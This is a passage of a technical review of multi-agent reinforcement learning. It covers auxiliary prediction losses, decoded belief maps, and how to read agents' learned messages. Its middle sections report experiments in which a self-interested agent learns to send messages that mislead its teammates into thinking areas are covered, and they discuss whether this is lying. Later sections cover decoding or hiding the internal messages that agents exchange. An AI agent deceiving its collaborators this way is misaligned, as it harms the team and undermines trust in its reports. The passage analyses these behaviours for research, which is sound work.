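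Huang, Katz and colleagues removed the predictions from BEPAL one at a time to find out what each contributes. They ran these tests in the predator-prey game, on a 12×12 board with ten obstacles, and in Google Research Football, a simulator in which three attackers with limited vision try to score against a defender and a goalkeeper.

| Training | Predator-prey, average steps | Football, success rate |
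|---|---|---|
| Both predictions | 22.21 | 83.64% |
| Motion only | 24.52 | 72.97% |
| Reward only | 36.86 | 19.14% |
| Neither | 39.37 | 8.35% |

Most of the benefit comes from predicting motion. Adding motion prediction saves 14.65 steps if the agents already predict rewards and 14.85 if they do not. In football it adds about 64.5 percentage points either way. Adding reward prediction saves only 2 to 3 steps, and in football it adds about 11 points, whether or not the agents also predict motion. The two kinds of prediction therefore seem to help largely independently.

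Without either prediction, the predators came close to the limit of 40 steps, so they rarely finished the game and had a lot of room to improve. Huang, Khan and colleagues found that the gain depends heavily on the system it is measured against. In a simulated warehouse where robots fetch shelves, all agents first imitated a hand-written teacher and then continued with reinforcement learning. TarMAC ended with a reward of 0.04, while the version of BEPAL that broadcasts messages in the same way reached 14.11. MAGIC, which passes messages along a learned network of connections, reached 12.29 without the predictions, and its BEPAL counterpart reached 13.27.

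Extra predictions do not always help. According to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), no theory guarantees that they benefit the main task. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) added an extra loss to help agents learn from an expert in a Minecraft-like game. Agents that trained alongside the expert averaged 15.44 achievements per episode with this loss and 14.44 without it, a difference smaller than either group's standard deviation. Agents that could not see the expert also averaged 15.44.

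### Accurate predictions and good play

Huang, Katz and colleagues also compared the accuracy of the predictions with how well the agents played, using the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Averaged over both games, performance had a correlation of 0.55 with the accuracy of reward predictions and 0.41 with that of motion predictions. The correlation was higher for reward predictions even though agents can do without them more easily than they can do without motion predictions.

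Huang, Katz and colleagues explain this by pointing to the critic, which estimates future reward from the same hidden state as the reward predictor. When one is accurate, the other usually is too, and a good critic leads to a good policy. Accurate reward predictions are therefore partly a sign that training is going well, and adding them gives the agents little that the critic does not already provide.

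Progress in training could produce a similar correlation even if better predictions did not improve play. Each point in the 2026 plots is one training episode, so the data may mix early episodes, when predictions and play were both poor, with later ones, when both had improved. In football, prediction error and success rate had a rank correlation of −0.94 and a Pearson correlation of −0.40. Huang, Khan and colleagues take such results as confirmation that the extra training improves performance, but the ablation is much better evidence for that.

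Similarly, if successful teams have accurate belief maps, that alone does not show that the information on the maps made them successful.

### Why a better score does not show that agents use the map

The comparison between BAMS and BAMS-R shows that the map loss improved training. It does not show that the trained agents act on the facts the decoder displays, because a hidden state can contain information that the policy does not use.

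In BAMS, one layer converts the 64 numbers of the hidden state into seven scores, five for moves and two for gate settings. Each score is a weighted sum of those numbers, so the hidden state can change in at least 64 − 7 = 57 independent directions without affecting any score. The decoder has its own weights and can respond to changes in those directions. The prey's position could therefore appear clearly on the map without affecting the agent's next move.

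It could still have an effect later, because the LSTM carries the hidden state forward and teammates may receive that state as a message. Training on reward also encourages the policy to use any helpful information. But the agents' scores don't show whether the policy learned to do so.

The map loss could also improve play even if the policy doesn't use everything on the map. To reduce its map error, an agent has to learn to recognise walls, teammates and the prey and to keep track of its own movements, and the policy may benefit from these skills. An agent might, for example, use its memory of its own path to avoid walking in circles, but ignore what the map shows about the areas its teammates have explored.

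Experiments with single agents support the idea that learning to make a prediction can help an agent even if the prediction itself isn't particularly useful. *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* (2021) describes agents that learned to predict randomly chosen features of what they would observe after random sequences of actions. In Atari games and DeepMind Lab's 3D environments, they performed about as well as agents trained on carefully designed predictions. The random predictions produced useful representations even when the reward did not shape them. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021) also reports strong results from random prediction targets in Atari games where rewards are rare.

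In BEPAL, predicting motion helped far more than predicting reward, so the content of the prediction clearly matters. For BAMS, Luo and colleagues compare the full map only with no map. A useful control would be to train agents on a scrambled map, with the same number of values assigned to the wrong cells. If those agents improved as much as BAMS did, the improvement could not depend on the map being correct. Even if the correct map worked clearly better, that would show only how it affects training. Finding out what the policy uses during play requires intervening on the hidden state or the messages.

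### Giving the prediction to the policy

Some designers make the prediction an input to the agent's decision. Pritz and Leung do this with their belief model, which they train on recorded games of agents moving at random. During play, the model produces several samples of the possible state, and their average is

b(hᵢ) = (1/m) · Σⱼ ŝⱼ,

where m is the number of samples and ŝⱼ is one of them. The agent combines this average, which includes an estimate of the uncertainty, with its current observation. A value function then scores each action on that basis, and the agent takes the best one.

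In three of four games, this method achieved better final results than two recurrent systems trained on reward alone. It did poorly in the fourth, where only two of ten agents know which fields carry the higher rewards and the others have to infer this from those two agents' movements. Pritz and Leung point out that the belief model was trained on random movements, which contain no such clues. It therefore could not learn them, and it passed its errors on to the agents that took its beliefs as input.

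Liu, Li and Amato (2026), in *Cross-Modal Navigation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use predictions in a system called CRONA, in which two agents search a simulated building without communicating. One sees and the other hears. The hearing agent predicts the location and category of the sound's source, and both predictions go to its policy and to the critic. In a house with five bedrooms, the full system found all its targets in 64.62% of episodes. The ablation had these results:

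| Predictions available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Location and category | 64.62% |
| Location only | 62.58% |
| Category only | 26.16% |
| Neither | 31.40% |

Location is clearly important, but category makes little difference even though the policy receives it, so giving the policy a prediction does not guarantee that the policy depends on it. The large drop in success rate without location does not prove such dependence either. Removing the location prediction also removes an input to the critic and a training signal for the network, and the success rate does not separate these effects from the loss of the policy's input. The policy also receives features taken directly from the sound, so it may be able to work out the location without the explicit prediction.

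*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) trains teams of language models with a recurrent network that summarises each agent's situation as a vector, which the policy receives. Separate layers use the network to predict the partner's next action and hidden facts about the task, but only during training. As in BAMS, these predictions help shape the vector the agents act on, but the agents never receive the predictions themselves.

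The strictest design removes every other route to the action. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes a "concept bottleneck" in which one network f turns an agent's observation into estimates of named facts, such as a teammate's location, and a second network chooses the action from these estimates alone:

π(a | o) = π_act(a | f(o)).

A predator built this way would have to choose its move from its belief map alone, so its observations could affect the move only through the displayed values. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an expert can change the agents' behavior at run time by correcting a wrong estimate.

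Even with a bottleneck, the policy may not use every value, because the second network can learn to ignore some of them. A value may also carry information that its label doesn't suggest. If the estimates can take any value between 0 and 1, the difference between 0.31 and 0.32 in an empty cell could encode something unrelated to that cell. The policy also loses any useful information that the designer left out of the bottleneck. A predator restricted to the three layers of a BAMS map, for example, would have no information about how many steps remained in the game.

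## Reading messages with a decoder trained afterwards

The BAMS decoder learns alongside the agents and changes what they learn. A post hoc decoder learns from recordings of the agents' messages after they have finished training, without changing their networks. It can therefore show what agents put into their messages when only reward shaped their training. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built such a decoder for a team that explores a board together. They then trained one agent to collect reward only for itself and used the decoder to examine its messages.

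### How the agents share what they have covered

Six agents move on a 24×24 board where 40% of the cells are obstacles. An agent gets a reward of 1 each time it enters a cell that no agent has visited before, so it wastes time in areas its teammates have already covered.

Each agent keeps a map of the cells it has covered itself. Its observation zᵢ is centred on the agent and contains the part of this map and the obstacles within its field of view. A convolutional encoder f turns the observation into a vector xᵢ = f(zᵢ), which the agent sends to every agent within a fixed distance. Unlike the hidden state that a BAMS agent sends, this vector encodes only the current observation, so it contains information about the agent's past only through the coverage map.

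A graph network, which represents agents as points and communication links as lines between them, combines the messages:

X′ = Σₖ Sᵏ X Hₖ, for k = 0, 1, …, K.

Each row of X is one agent's message. The matrix S records which agents can reach each other, and its power Sᵏ collects messages over k links. For k = 0 an agent gets its own message, for k = 1 it gets the sum of the messages from agents in range, and for k = 2 it gets what those neighbours pass on from their own neighbours. The learned matrices Hₖ determine what to extract at each distance. A further nonlinear step produces X′, and agent i's policy receives only row i of X′ when choosing a move.

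### Training the interpreter

Blumenkamp and Prorok call their decoder an interpreter and define it as the inverse of the encoder. Given a message f(z), it should return the observation z:

f⁻¹(f(z)) ≈ z.

To train the interpreter, they recorded pairs of observations and messages from the cooperative agents. Successive steps of a game look similar, so they kept each step with a probability of 10%, or about 35 steps from a game of 346. They used 50,000 pairs for training, 10,000 to choose the best version and 5,000 for the final test. The interpreter expands the message into a grid through convolutions and layers that double the grid's width. It produces a single map layer showing the sender's coverage, with one value between 0 and 1 for each cell.

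The training loss is binary cross-entropy. For a cell with correct value y (1 if covered, 0 if not) and decoded value p, it is

ℓ(y, p) = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

The cross-entropy loss for a covered cell is 0.11 if the predicted value is 0.9, 2.30 if it is 0.1, and 4.61 if it is 0.01. Between 0.1 and 0.01, the squared error that BAMS uses would rise only from 0.81 to 0.98, so cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes much more heavily.

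Blumenkamp and Prorok exclude some cells from the loss with a mask, multiplying each cell's loss by 1 or 0 before summing the losses. They do this because they care only about features that agents need for efficient collaboration, and they apply the same mask when they score the interpreter. For example, a designer might exclude obstacle cells because agents can never cover them. The interpreter gets no feedback on excluded cells, so the values shown there in a picture are meaningless.

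The score is mean average precision. To compute it, we choose a threshold and mark every cell with a value at or above it as covered. Precision is the share of marked cells that really are covered, and recall is the share of covered cells that we have marked. Suppose five cells have the decoded values 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and the first, second and fourth are covered. Lowering the threshold step by step gives:

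| Threshold | Cells marked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 3/4 | 3/3 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 3/5 | 3/3 |

Average precision weights each precision P by the gain in recall R since the previous threshold, according to scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a widely used software library:

AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ.

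Here it is 1/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 3/4, or about 0.92. Mean average precision is the average of several such scores. Only the order of the values matters, so halving all five would leave the score at 0.92. In a large map where 60% of the cells are covered, a random order would score about 0.6 on average, which is one reason decoders need control tests.

### Reading at the sender and at the receiver

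Blumenkamp and Prorok decode the agents' vectors at two points. The first is the message xᵢ, before the sender transmits it. The interpreter turns xᵢ into a map of the sender's own coverage, which agrees well with the true coverage map when the agents are cooperative.

The second place they decode is the output of the graph network, after the receiver has combined its own encoding with its teammates' messages. They trained an interpreter to reconstruct from this output the team's coverage of the area around the receiver, counting a cell as covered if any agent has covered it. The decoded map therefore shows what information the receiver has about the team's progress, including in places it has never visited.

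Suppose agent 1 has covered a corridor and agent 2 has not. A decoder at the sender can show whether agent 1's message contains the corridor, but not whether that information survives summation with four other messages or whether agent 2 is close enough to receive it. A decoder at the receiver covers both steps, but if the corridor is missing, we can't tell where the information was lost. Decoding at both places narrows down where the loss occurred. In BAMS, a single decoder does both because the messages are copies of hidden states.

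### An agent trained for its own reward

The six agents first learned to maximise the team's total reward. Blumenkamp and Prorok then replaced one of them with a self-interested agent and trained it to maximise its own reward, keeping the other agents' networks fixed. They repeated the experiment in two more games. In split coverage, the agents start in the left half of a board and earn rewards only in the right half, which they enter through a single cell. In path planning, each of 16 agents on a 12×12 board travels to its own goal and earns 1 for every step it spends there, but no two agents can occupy the same cell.

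The table gives the average return per agent, which is the total reward an agent collects in a game.

| Game and group | Cooperative team | Self-interested agent sends | Self-interested agent silent | After re-adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, cooperative agents | 67.1 | 45.6 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| Coverage, self-interested agent | – | 103.7 | 45.5 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage, cooperative agents | 52.9 | 34.8 | 47.5 | 50.8 |
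| Split coverage, self-interested agent | – | 90.9 | 27.6 | 10.4 |
| Path planning, cooperative agents | 29.1 | 8.9 | 28.0 | 27.1 |
| Path planning, self-interested agent | – | 37.7 | 17.8 | 5.6 |

In the first coverage game, the self-interested agent earned 103.7 when it could send messages and 45.5 when it could not, a gain of 128%. The cooperative agents' earnings fell from 67.1 before it arrived to 45.6 afterwards.

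This fall probably overstates the harm from the messages. Six agents averaging 67.1 cells would have covered about 403, but the board has only about 346 free cells. Five would have covered 336, close to the totals in the other columns, so the total seems to have been divided by five. Comparing the two situations with a self-interested agent avoids this problem. When that agent began sending messages, it gained 58 cells and the other five together lost 65. The total barely changed, but a large share of it moved from the team to the sender.

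The decoded maps suggest how the self-interested agent misleads the others. In the published examples, the cooperative agents' messages decode to their true coverage, while the self-interested agent's messages decode to areas it has not covered. The interpreter's mean average precision is also clearly lower for the self-interested agent than for the others. When the self-interested agent sends messages, the maps of the team's coverage decoded from the receiving agents contain areas wrongly marked as covered. An agent that believes an area is covered has little reason to go there, which would leave those cells to the self-interested agent. In path planning, the self-interested agent's messages decode to a false goal.

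Blumenkamp and Prorok next let the cooperative agents continue training in the self-interested agent's presence. The cooperative agents' reward recovered to 60.8, slightly more than they had earned alongside a silent self-interested agent. The self-interested agent's reward fell to 32.9, well below what it had earned when silent. Its messages, which might be called deceptive, helped it only while the other agents could not learn from the consequences.

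As a control, the researchers removed the competition by dividing the board into two halves that no agent could cross between. The self-interested agent was on the left and the cooperative agents were on the right, but messages could still pass between the halves. Whether the self-interested agent communicated then made no difference to any agent's performance. This fits the training method, since an agent gains no reward from misleading agents that cannot reach its cells. Equal performance does not show that the messages were accurate, however, because the agent had no incentive to keep them accurate either.

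### Whether the agent lies

Blumenkamp and Prorok predicted that an agent competing for limited rewards would "start lying about its state and observations", and they describe the decoded messages as false. However, the interpreter learned to decode the cooperative agents' messages, and the self-interested agent has since changed how it encodes its own. It might still be encoding its true coverage in a way the interpreter cannot read, and the low precision score fits this explanation just as well as it fits lying.

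Decoders do fail in this way on unfamiliar codes. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) trained 25 separate teams on a task in which an aerial observer sees which of four sectors holds the goal and a ground vehicle has to drive there. The observer can send one of four symbols at each step. A decoder trained on one team's symbols identified the correct sector 53.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for always guessing the most common sector. It was right only 27.1% of the time on symbols from other teams, whose observers were not lying but had learned different codes. Relabelling the symbols to match as well as possible raised this to just 41.6%.

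But unlike those observers, the self-interested agent learned its code by sending messages to teammates whose networks were fixed, so they still interpreted messages in the old way. We can therefore ask what its messages meant to those teammates.

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, offer a definition of meaning that fits this case. They set out to translate agents' message vectors, which they call "neuralese", into English, and needed a way to tell when two messages mean the same thing. Their answer is that a message's meaning is the belief it produces in a listener:

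β(z_a, x_b) = p(x_a | z_a, x_b) = p(z_a | x_a) · p(x_a, x_b) / Σ p(z_a | x′_a) · p(x′_a, x_b).

Here x_a is what speaker a observes, z_a is its message, and x_b is what listener b observes. The sum runs over everything the speaker might have observed. The key term, p(z_a | x_a), is the probability that a speaker who observes x_a sends z_a. This term describes the code, which the definition assumes both players share.

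Suppose the speaker has covered a certain corridor with probability 0.5. Cooperative agents send message z in 90% of cases if they have covered it and in 10% if they have not. A listener that relies on this code and receives z arrives at a belief of

0.9 · 0.5 / (0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 0.5) = 0.9

that the speaker has covered the corridor. Now a self-interested speaker reverses the code and sends z in 90% of cases when it has not covered the corridor, and in 10% when it has. The listener, whose network has not changed, still arrives at 0.9, although the correct probability is now 0.1.

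For this message, a decoder trained on the cooperative agents would output about 0.9, which is what the listener believes. A decoder trained on the self-interested agent's own messages and observations would output about 0.1, which is the correct inference about what the speaker has covered. The message can therefore mislead listeners while still carrying accurate information about the speaker's coverage.

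On this reading, the interpreter is suitable for estimating how the team understands the new messages because it was trained on the old code, but it is unsuitable for finding out what information those messages still contain. That would require training a second interpreter on the self-interested agent's own pairs of messages and coverage. If the second interpreter recovered the true coverage, the agent would have changed its code without removing the information.

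Re-adaptation can be explained the same way. As the cooperative agents continue to train, they can adjust to the new code, so that z lowers their belief to 0.1 instead of raising it to 0.9. They could also learn to ignore such messages and keep their belief at 0.5. We cannot tell from the returns which of these happened. We might not be able to tell from the old interpreter either, because further training can also change the cooperative agents' code.

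The definition also explains why decoding at the receiver is useful. The belief β depends on x_b, what the listener itself has seen, so a listener that can see there are no tracks in the corridor should not be fooled by a message. The interpreter for outgoing messages leaves out x_b, but the graph network's output includes the receiver's own encoding, so a map decoded from that output comes closer to the belief in the formula. The map is still an estimate, because the self-interested agent's messages may push the receiver's vector outside the range on which the interpreter was trained.

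The agents also may not compute a belief at all. Andreas and colleagues treat the listener as an ideal reasoner, but note that neither people nor trained agents generally compute beliefs explicitly. Reward depends on what the listener does, and a message can cause the right action without causing the right belief. In their example game, a listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the size of a hidden shape. One language has a word for each shape, and the other has only "few" and "many" for the number of sides. The most accurate translation of "hexagon" is "many", but only "few" makes the listener pull the correct lever, so a translator concerned only with getting the right action would choose the inaccurate word.

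The self-interested agent's reward depended on where its teammates went, and its training did not require it to produce any particular belief in them. Its messages may have worked by making areas look covered to the teammates, as the maps suggest, or by affecting their policy in some way that the coverage layer only partly reflects.

Whether this counts as lying also depends on how lying is defined. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) cites Bond and Robinson's (1988) definition of deception as false communication that benefits the communicator. By this definition, the agent deceives its teammates if we judge falsity by the listeners' code. If lying also requires an intention to create a false belief, the experiment gives much less support for calling this lying. The agent receives its true coverage map as input, but the maps and returns do not show that it represents what its teammates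 believe. Blumenkamp and Prorok point out that such agents need not be designed to be adversarial, and that they merely disregard the rewards of others.

### Translating messages into words

Andreas and colleagues also used their definition for its original purpose, translating agents' messages into English. For each message, they looked for the English phrase that produces the most similar belief. They measured the difference between beliefs with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become less alike, and averaged it over the situations in which the message might occur.

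They proved that accurate beliefs limit the loss in expected reward. In a simplified game with one message, one action and a reward between 0 and 1, an ideal listener loses at most √(2D) if the translation it receives has an average divergence of at most D. For D = 0.02, the maximum loss is 0.2. When D is 0.5 or more, the limit is at least 1 and guarantees nothing, since the listener can't lose more than 1 anyway.

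In practice, translation was difficult, and the hardest test was a driving game for two cars that could not see each other. The researchers collected nearly 400 games between people, with more than 2,000 messages, to learn what human players say in which situations. A listener then read a message and guessed which of two situations the speaker had been in. Random guessing gives 50%. Agents reading other agents' messages were right 85% of the time. A simulated human reading English translations of the agents' messages was right 57% of the time, and an agent reading translated human messages was right 61% of the time. Either the translation lost most of the content, or the English phrases from this game had no good equivalents for it. A map avoids the second problem because it can show coordinates that people don't usually put into words, but it can show only facts the designer has provided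 a layer for.

Chauhan and Bera's team shows that a decoder for a single fact can miss part of a message. The aerial observer and the ground vehicle succeeded in 98% of games, although the decoder identified the goal's sector only 9 percentage points more often than the simplest guess. The symbols carried about as much information about the direction the vehicle had to steer as about the sector, so a decoder for the sector alone would miss much of the information in the code.

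### Picturing what a message makes a listener expect

Andreas and colleagues calculate a listener's belief from the outside. In *Emergent Communication with World Models*, Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky (2020) built a listener that uses a component they call a language world model to form such a belief as a separate step, and then acts on it.

Their game takes place on a small grid with a forking path and a flag at the end of one branch. The speaker sees the entire grid and sends a single symbol. The listener sees only one cell in each direction and has time to explore only one branch, so without useful messages it finds the flag in about half of the games.

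The listener first compresses its current view into a vector zₜ. When a message mₜ arrives, the language world model predicts the compressed views for the rest of the game:

P(zₜ₊₁, …, z_T | mₜ, zₜ).

It stores the result in a memory vector, also called β, which the policy receives together with the current view. Another part of the system has learned to turn compressed views back into images. Applying it to β produces a picture of what the listener expects based on the message.

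For one symbol, the picture shows the left corridor, and for another the right. Early in training, the pictures for a given symbol only resemble the general look of the game. Later, the flag appears in the correct corridor, but the picture still includes much of the path. The listener learns from what it sees after each message, and in this game it always passes through the corridor on its way to the flag, so it has no basis for separating the path from the flag. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky acknowledge that the difference between "go left" and "the flag is down the left corridor" does not matter here, and they expect that more varied environments would make the meanings more precise.

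An advantage of this design over the interpreter is that the policy receives the same vector that the picture is decoded from. The interpreter is trained on what the sender observed, whereas the language world model is trained on what the listener later saw, so the listener can learn the meaning of messages from its own experience, without access to the speaker's observations or the simulator's state.

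This works only if speakers are reliable. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky list among their assumptions that speakers are trustworthy, that objects stay in place, and that messages are consistently linked to what the listener later finds. If a speaker swapped its two symbols after training, the listener would picture the flag in the wrong corridor, and the picture would accurately show a false belief. The false areas in Blumenkamp and Prorok's maps are most plausibly accurate pictures of false beliefs too.

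### Who can build a decoder

Qiu goes too far in calling BAMS messages encrypted to anyone without the trained model. The post hoc interpreter was trained on 50,000 pairs of the encoder's inputs and outputs, so anyone who had those pairs could have trained the same interpreter without seeing the weights of the agents' networks.

Simpler decoders may need fewer examples. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) uses logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the inputs, to read items' locations, scores and appearance times from foraging agents' messages. It trains each decoder on 3,500 recorded chains of messages and tests it on 1,500. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) searches agents' messages for recurring patterns and links these patterns to attributes of what the agents observed. Both methods require a record of the facts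 behind the messages, but not the agents' weights.

Pairs of messages and their contents may be easy to obtain. In the coverage game, an agent's coverage map records where it has been, so an outsider who watched it move could draw the correct map for each message. Modern encryption is designed to withstand an attacker who has many such pairs, but a learned code offers no such protection. Training even encourages a regular relationship between content and message, because the receivers have to learn it too.

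Privacy researchers therefore treat learned messages as a possible leak. *DPMAC* (2023) protects the agents' private information by having each sender draw its messages at random from a learned distribution, while receivers learn to cope with the noise. *LCGuard* (2026) considers language-model agents that exchange internal vectors instead of text. An eavesdropper trains a decoder to reconstruct a sensitive input from these vectors, and the leakage is how much better the decoder does than a guess made without the vectors. The eavesdropper may see a single link or all the traffic. The all-traffic case matters for a team of predators because several messages together could reveal more than any one of them.

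An outsider without paired examples faces a harder problem. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (Cope and McBurney, 2025) tackles it by using the listener's behaviour. In the paper's game, a speaker sees a goal on a grid and sends a message to a listener, which has to walk there. The outsider sees the message and the listener's moves, but neither the goal nor the listener's position. It knows the rules of the game and assumes that both players act optimally.

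On a board with four rows and four columns, a listener receives a certain message, then moves right twice and up once. An optimal listener would not walk into a wall or away from the goal, so it must have started in one of the two left columns, and the goal must be in one of the two right ones. By the same reasoning, the goal is in one of the top three rows. That leaves six of the 16 cells. In another game, the same message leads to one move left and two moves up, which places the goal in the three left columns and the top two rows. Only two cells are consistent with both games.

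Cope and McBurney trained a neural network to make this kind of inference on a 5×5 board. It predicts the goal from the message, and it predicts the listener's starting position from the message and the moves. A model of the game then simulates what an optimal listener would do from that position, and training reduces the difference between the simulated and observed moves. The network located 12 of the 25 goals exactly, was one step off for another 12, and was two steps off for the last.

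The test favoured the outsider. The researchers assigned one fixed message to each goal instead of letting agents learn a code, and each game contained only one message. The recorded moves also came from the same model of optimal play that the outsider used. A BAMS team sends vectors of 64 numbers that may never repeat exactly, so an outsider would have to work out which vectors have similar meanings before it could group games by message. The method also assumes that speaker and listener share a goal, so a self-interested speaker would cause further problems.

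Another approach is to look for similarities between the unknown code and a known one. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated text embeddings, which are vectors that represent passages of text, from one model's format to another's without any pairs of matching vectors or access to the unknown model. They trained on embeddings of two separate sets of a million text sequences, and could recover information about the original documents from the translated vectors. The method relies on the two models arranging similar texts in similar ways.

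An outsider could try the same with BAMS by training a separate team in the same game and translating the intercepted messages into that team's code, for which a decoder is available. This may not work well, because Chauhan and Bera's teams succeeded in 98% of games when speaker and listener had trained together but in only 14.4% when they came from different training runs. Even the best relabelling of the symbols left at least 77% of this gap. Translation might work better for BAMS, because a predator's messages are 64-number vectors, which offer far more structure to match than Chauhan and Bera's four symbols, and because they depend on a board whose layout the outsider knows.

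## What the values in a decoded map mean

Luo and colleagues explain in a caption that brighter cells in their maps are more likely to hold an agent or the prey, or to have been explored. The training loss partly supports this reading because, under the right conditions, it pushes each value towards a probability. That probability describes what an observer could infer from the agent's vector, and the agent itself may not compute it. The probability also depends on how the designers defined the correct map.

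### The best output for one cell

For one cell in one layer, the correct value y is 0 or 1, and the decoder produces a number c from the hidden state h. If the same hidden state occurs 1,000 times in the training games, and y is 1 in 300 of those cases, the decoder must still give the same output every time because it has no other input. An output of 0 has an average squared error of 0.30, an output of 0.5 has an error of 0.25, and an output of 0.3 has an error of 0.21, the lowest possible.

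In general, let p = P(y = 1 | h) be the probability that the cell's correct value is 1, given the hidden state. The expected squared error is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

The decoder has no influence on p(1 − p), and (c − p)² is zero only when c = p. For cross-entropy, the expected loss is

−p log c − (1 − p) log(1 − c).

Setting its derivative to zero gives p/c = (1 − p)/(1 − c), so again c = p. The BAMS decoder and Blumenkamp and Prorok's interpreter are therefore trained to output the same kind of number, despite their different losses. Both losses sum the errors of individual cells, so the result holds for every value in the map.

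Squared error penalises errors in small probabilities less than cross-entropy does. If the correct value is 1/135 and the decoder outputs 0.02, almost three times as much, the expected squared error rises by about 2% and the expected cross-entropy by about 12%. Training with squared error therefore does little to correct small probabilities, which make up most of the prey layer until a predator finds the prey.

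### When the output misses the probability

The derivation assumes that the decoder can produce any output for any hidden state, which a simple decoder cannot do. Suppose the hidden state is a single number that takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and the cell's probability is 0, 1 and 1 respectively. The straight line with the smallest squared error gives 0.17, 0.67 and 1.17. The last value is above 1, so it cannot be a probability.

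The BAMS decoder is more flexible than a straight line, but it may have the same problem. Its ReLU activations put no upper limit on positive values, and Qiu does not mention a sigmoid, which is commonly used to keep outputs between 0 and 1. Lowering every value above 1 to 1 would make the picture look right without correcting the fit. In the example, the middle value would still be 0.67 instead of 1.

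A decoder may also fail to find information that the agent has stored. In *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019) trained networks to predict future views in a simulated city, then used a separate decoder to draw a map of the city from the networks' memory. The maps were worse when the memory kept every past vector than when it compressed them. Gregor and colleagues think the uncompressed memory probably held the information too, but in a form their decoder could not easily read.

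The decoded values also depend on the amount of training data. A vector of 64 continuous numbers rarely repeats exactly, so the decoder has to learn which vectors to treat alike. A flexible decoder trained on too few games can memorise them instead. For a vector that occurs only once, its loss is lowest when it outputs the 0 or 1 that happened to be correct. Its values on new games will then tend to be too close to 0 or 1.

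Finally, the probability depends on the games in the training data. Suppose a predator's hidden state contains no information about a distant corner, and the decoder was trained on teams of five, which had explored that corner by the current step in 40% of games. The decoder's best output is 0.4. If teams of 15 have explored the corner by that step in 80% of games, the right value for them is 0.8, but the decoder will still output 0.4. When the agents and decoder are trained together, the agents also change while the decoder is learning, so the decoder's weights partly reflect earlier versions of the agents. Training the decoder a little longer after fixing the agents' weights would remove this mismatch.

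### Whose probability it is

Even a perfect decoder gives only the best prediction an observer could make from the vector. The agent may not calculate or use this probability. If an agent stored all its observations without combining them, a powerful decoder could reconstruct the agent's exact belief from them, even if the agent had never worked it out. Gregor and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest reserving the term "belief state" for a compact representation that is easy to access.

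The prediction also depends on which vectors the decoder receives. Gregor and colleagues give their map decoder both the hidden state and the cell state of an LSTM, whereas the BAMS decoder receives only the hidden state. These two kinds of decoder could produce different maps of the same moment, and both maps could be correct given their inputs.

We can state the relation to the exact belief more precisely. Let b be the exact probability that the cell's correct value is 1, given everything the agent has seen and been told. Many histories can lead to the same hidden state, and the best decoded value is the average of b over them:

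P(y = 1 | h) = E[b | h].

For example, suppose a predator's hidden state is the same whether 135 or 120 cells remain possible for the prey, and the two cases are equally common. The exact beliefs for one of the remaining cells are 0.0074 and 0.0083, but the best decoded value is 0.0079 in both cases.

The expected squared error of any decoder then has three parts:

E[(y − c)²] = E[b(1 − b)] + E[(b − p)²] + E[(p − c)²].

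The term b(1 − b) is the uncertainty that would remain even with the exact belief. The term (b − p)² measures the error from information about the agent's history that the hidden state has lost, and (p − c)² is the decoder's error. A post hoc decoder can reduce only the decoder's error. Joint training can reduce all three terms because it can also train the agents to retain more information and send more useful messages. The loss alone does not show how large each term is, so it cannot be used to determine whether a poor map comes from a hidden state that has lost information or from a weak decoder.

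### Separate cells and joint beliefs

Because the loss treats each cell separately, the decoder never learns how cells depend on each other. Values of 0.5 in cells A and B could therefore represent one prey that is equally likely to be in either cell, or two prey, one in A with probability 0.5 and the other independently in B with probability 0.5.

| Situation | Prey in A only | Prey in B only | Prey in both | Prey in neither | Values on the map |
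|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prey, in A or B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Two independent prey | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The maps are identical, but if a predator looks at A and finds it empty, the probability for B rises to 1 in the first case and stays at 0.5 in the second.

In the basic predator-prey game, a reader who knows that there is exactly one prey can rule out the second situation, but still can't tell how positions in different layers are related. Suppose a teammate and the prey are equally likely to be both in A or both in B. The map shows 0.5 for both cells in both layers, as it would if they were in different cells and both arrangements were equally likely. A predator searching for the prey should follow the teammate if the two share a cell and avoid it if they don't.

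A single layer of 144 yes-or-no cells has 2¹⁴⁴ possible combinations, which is too many to store. One alternative is to keep a sample of complete states, called particles. Tan and Xu (2026) do this in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, partly because the hidden states of recurrent networks are difficult to interpret as beliefs. Their method moves each particle forward using a learned model of the world, weights it by how well it fits the new observation, and draws a new set of particles according to those weights. If half the particles have the prey in A and half have it in B, seeing that A is empty eliminates the first half, so all the new particles have the prey in B.

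Pritz and Leung's belief model also samples complete states. These samples can preserve which facts belong together, but averaging them discards that information. If the states contain coordinates, the average can be a position that appears in none of the samples.

### Coordinates and arrows

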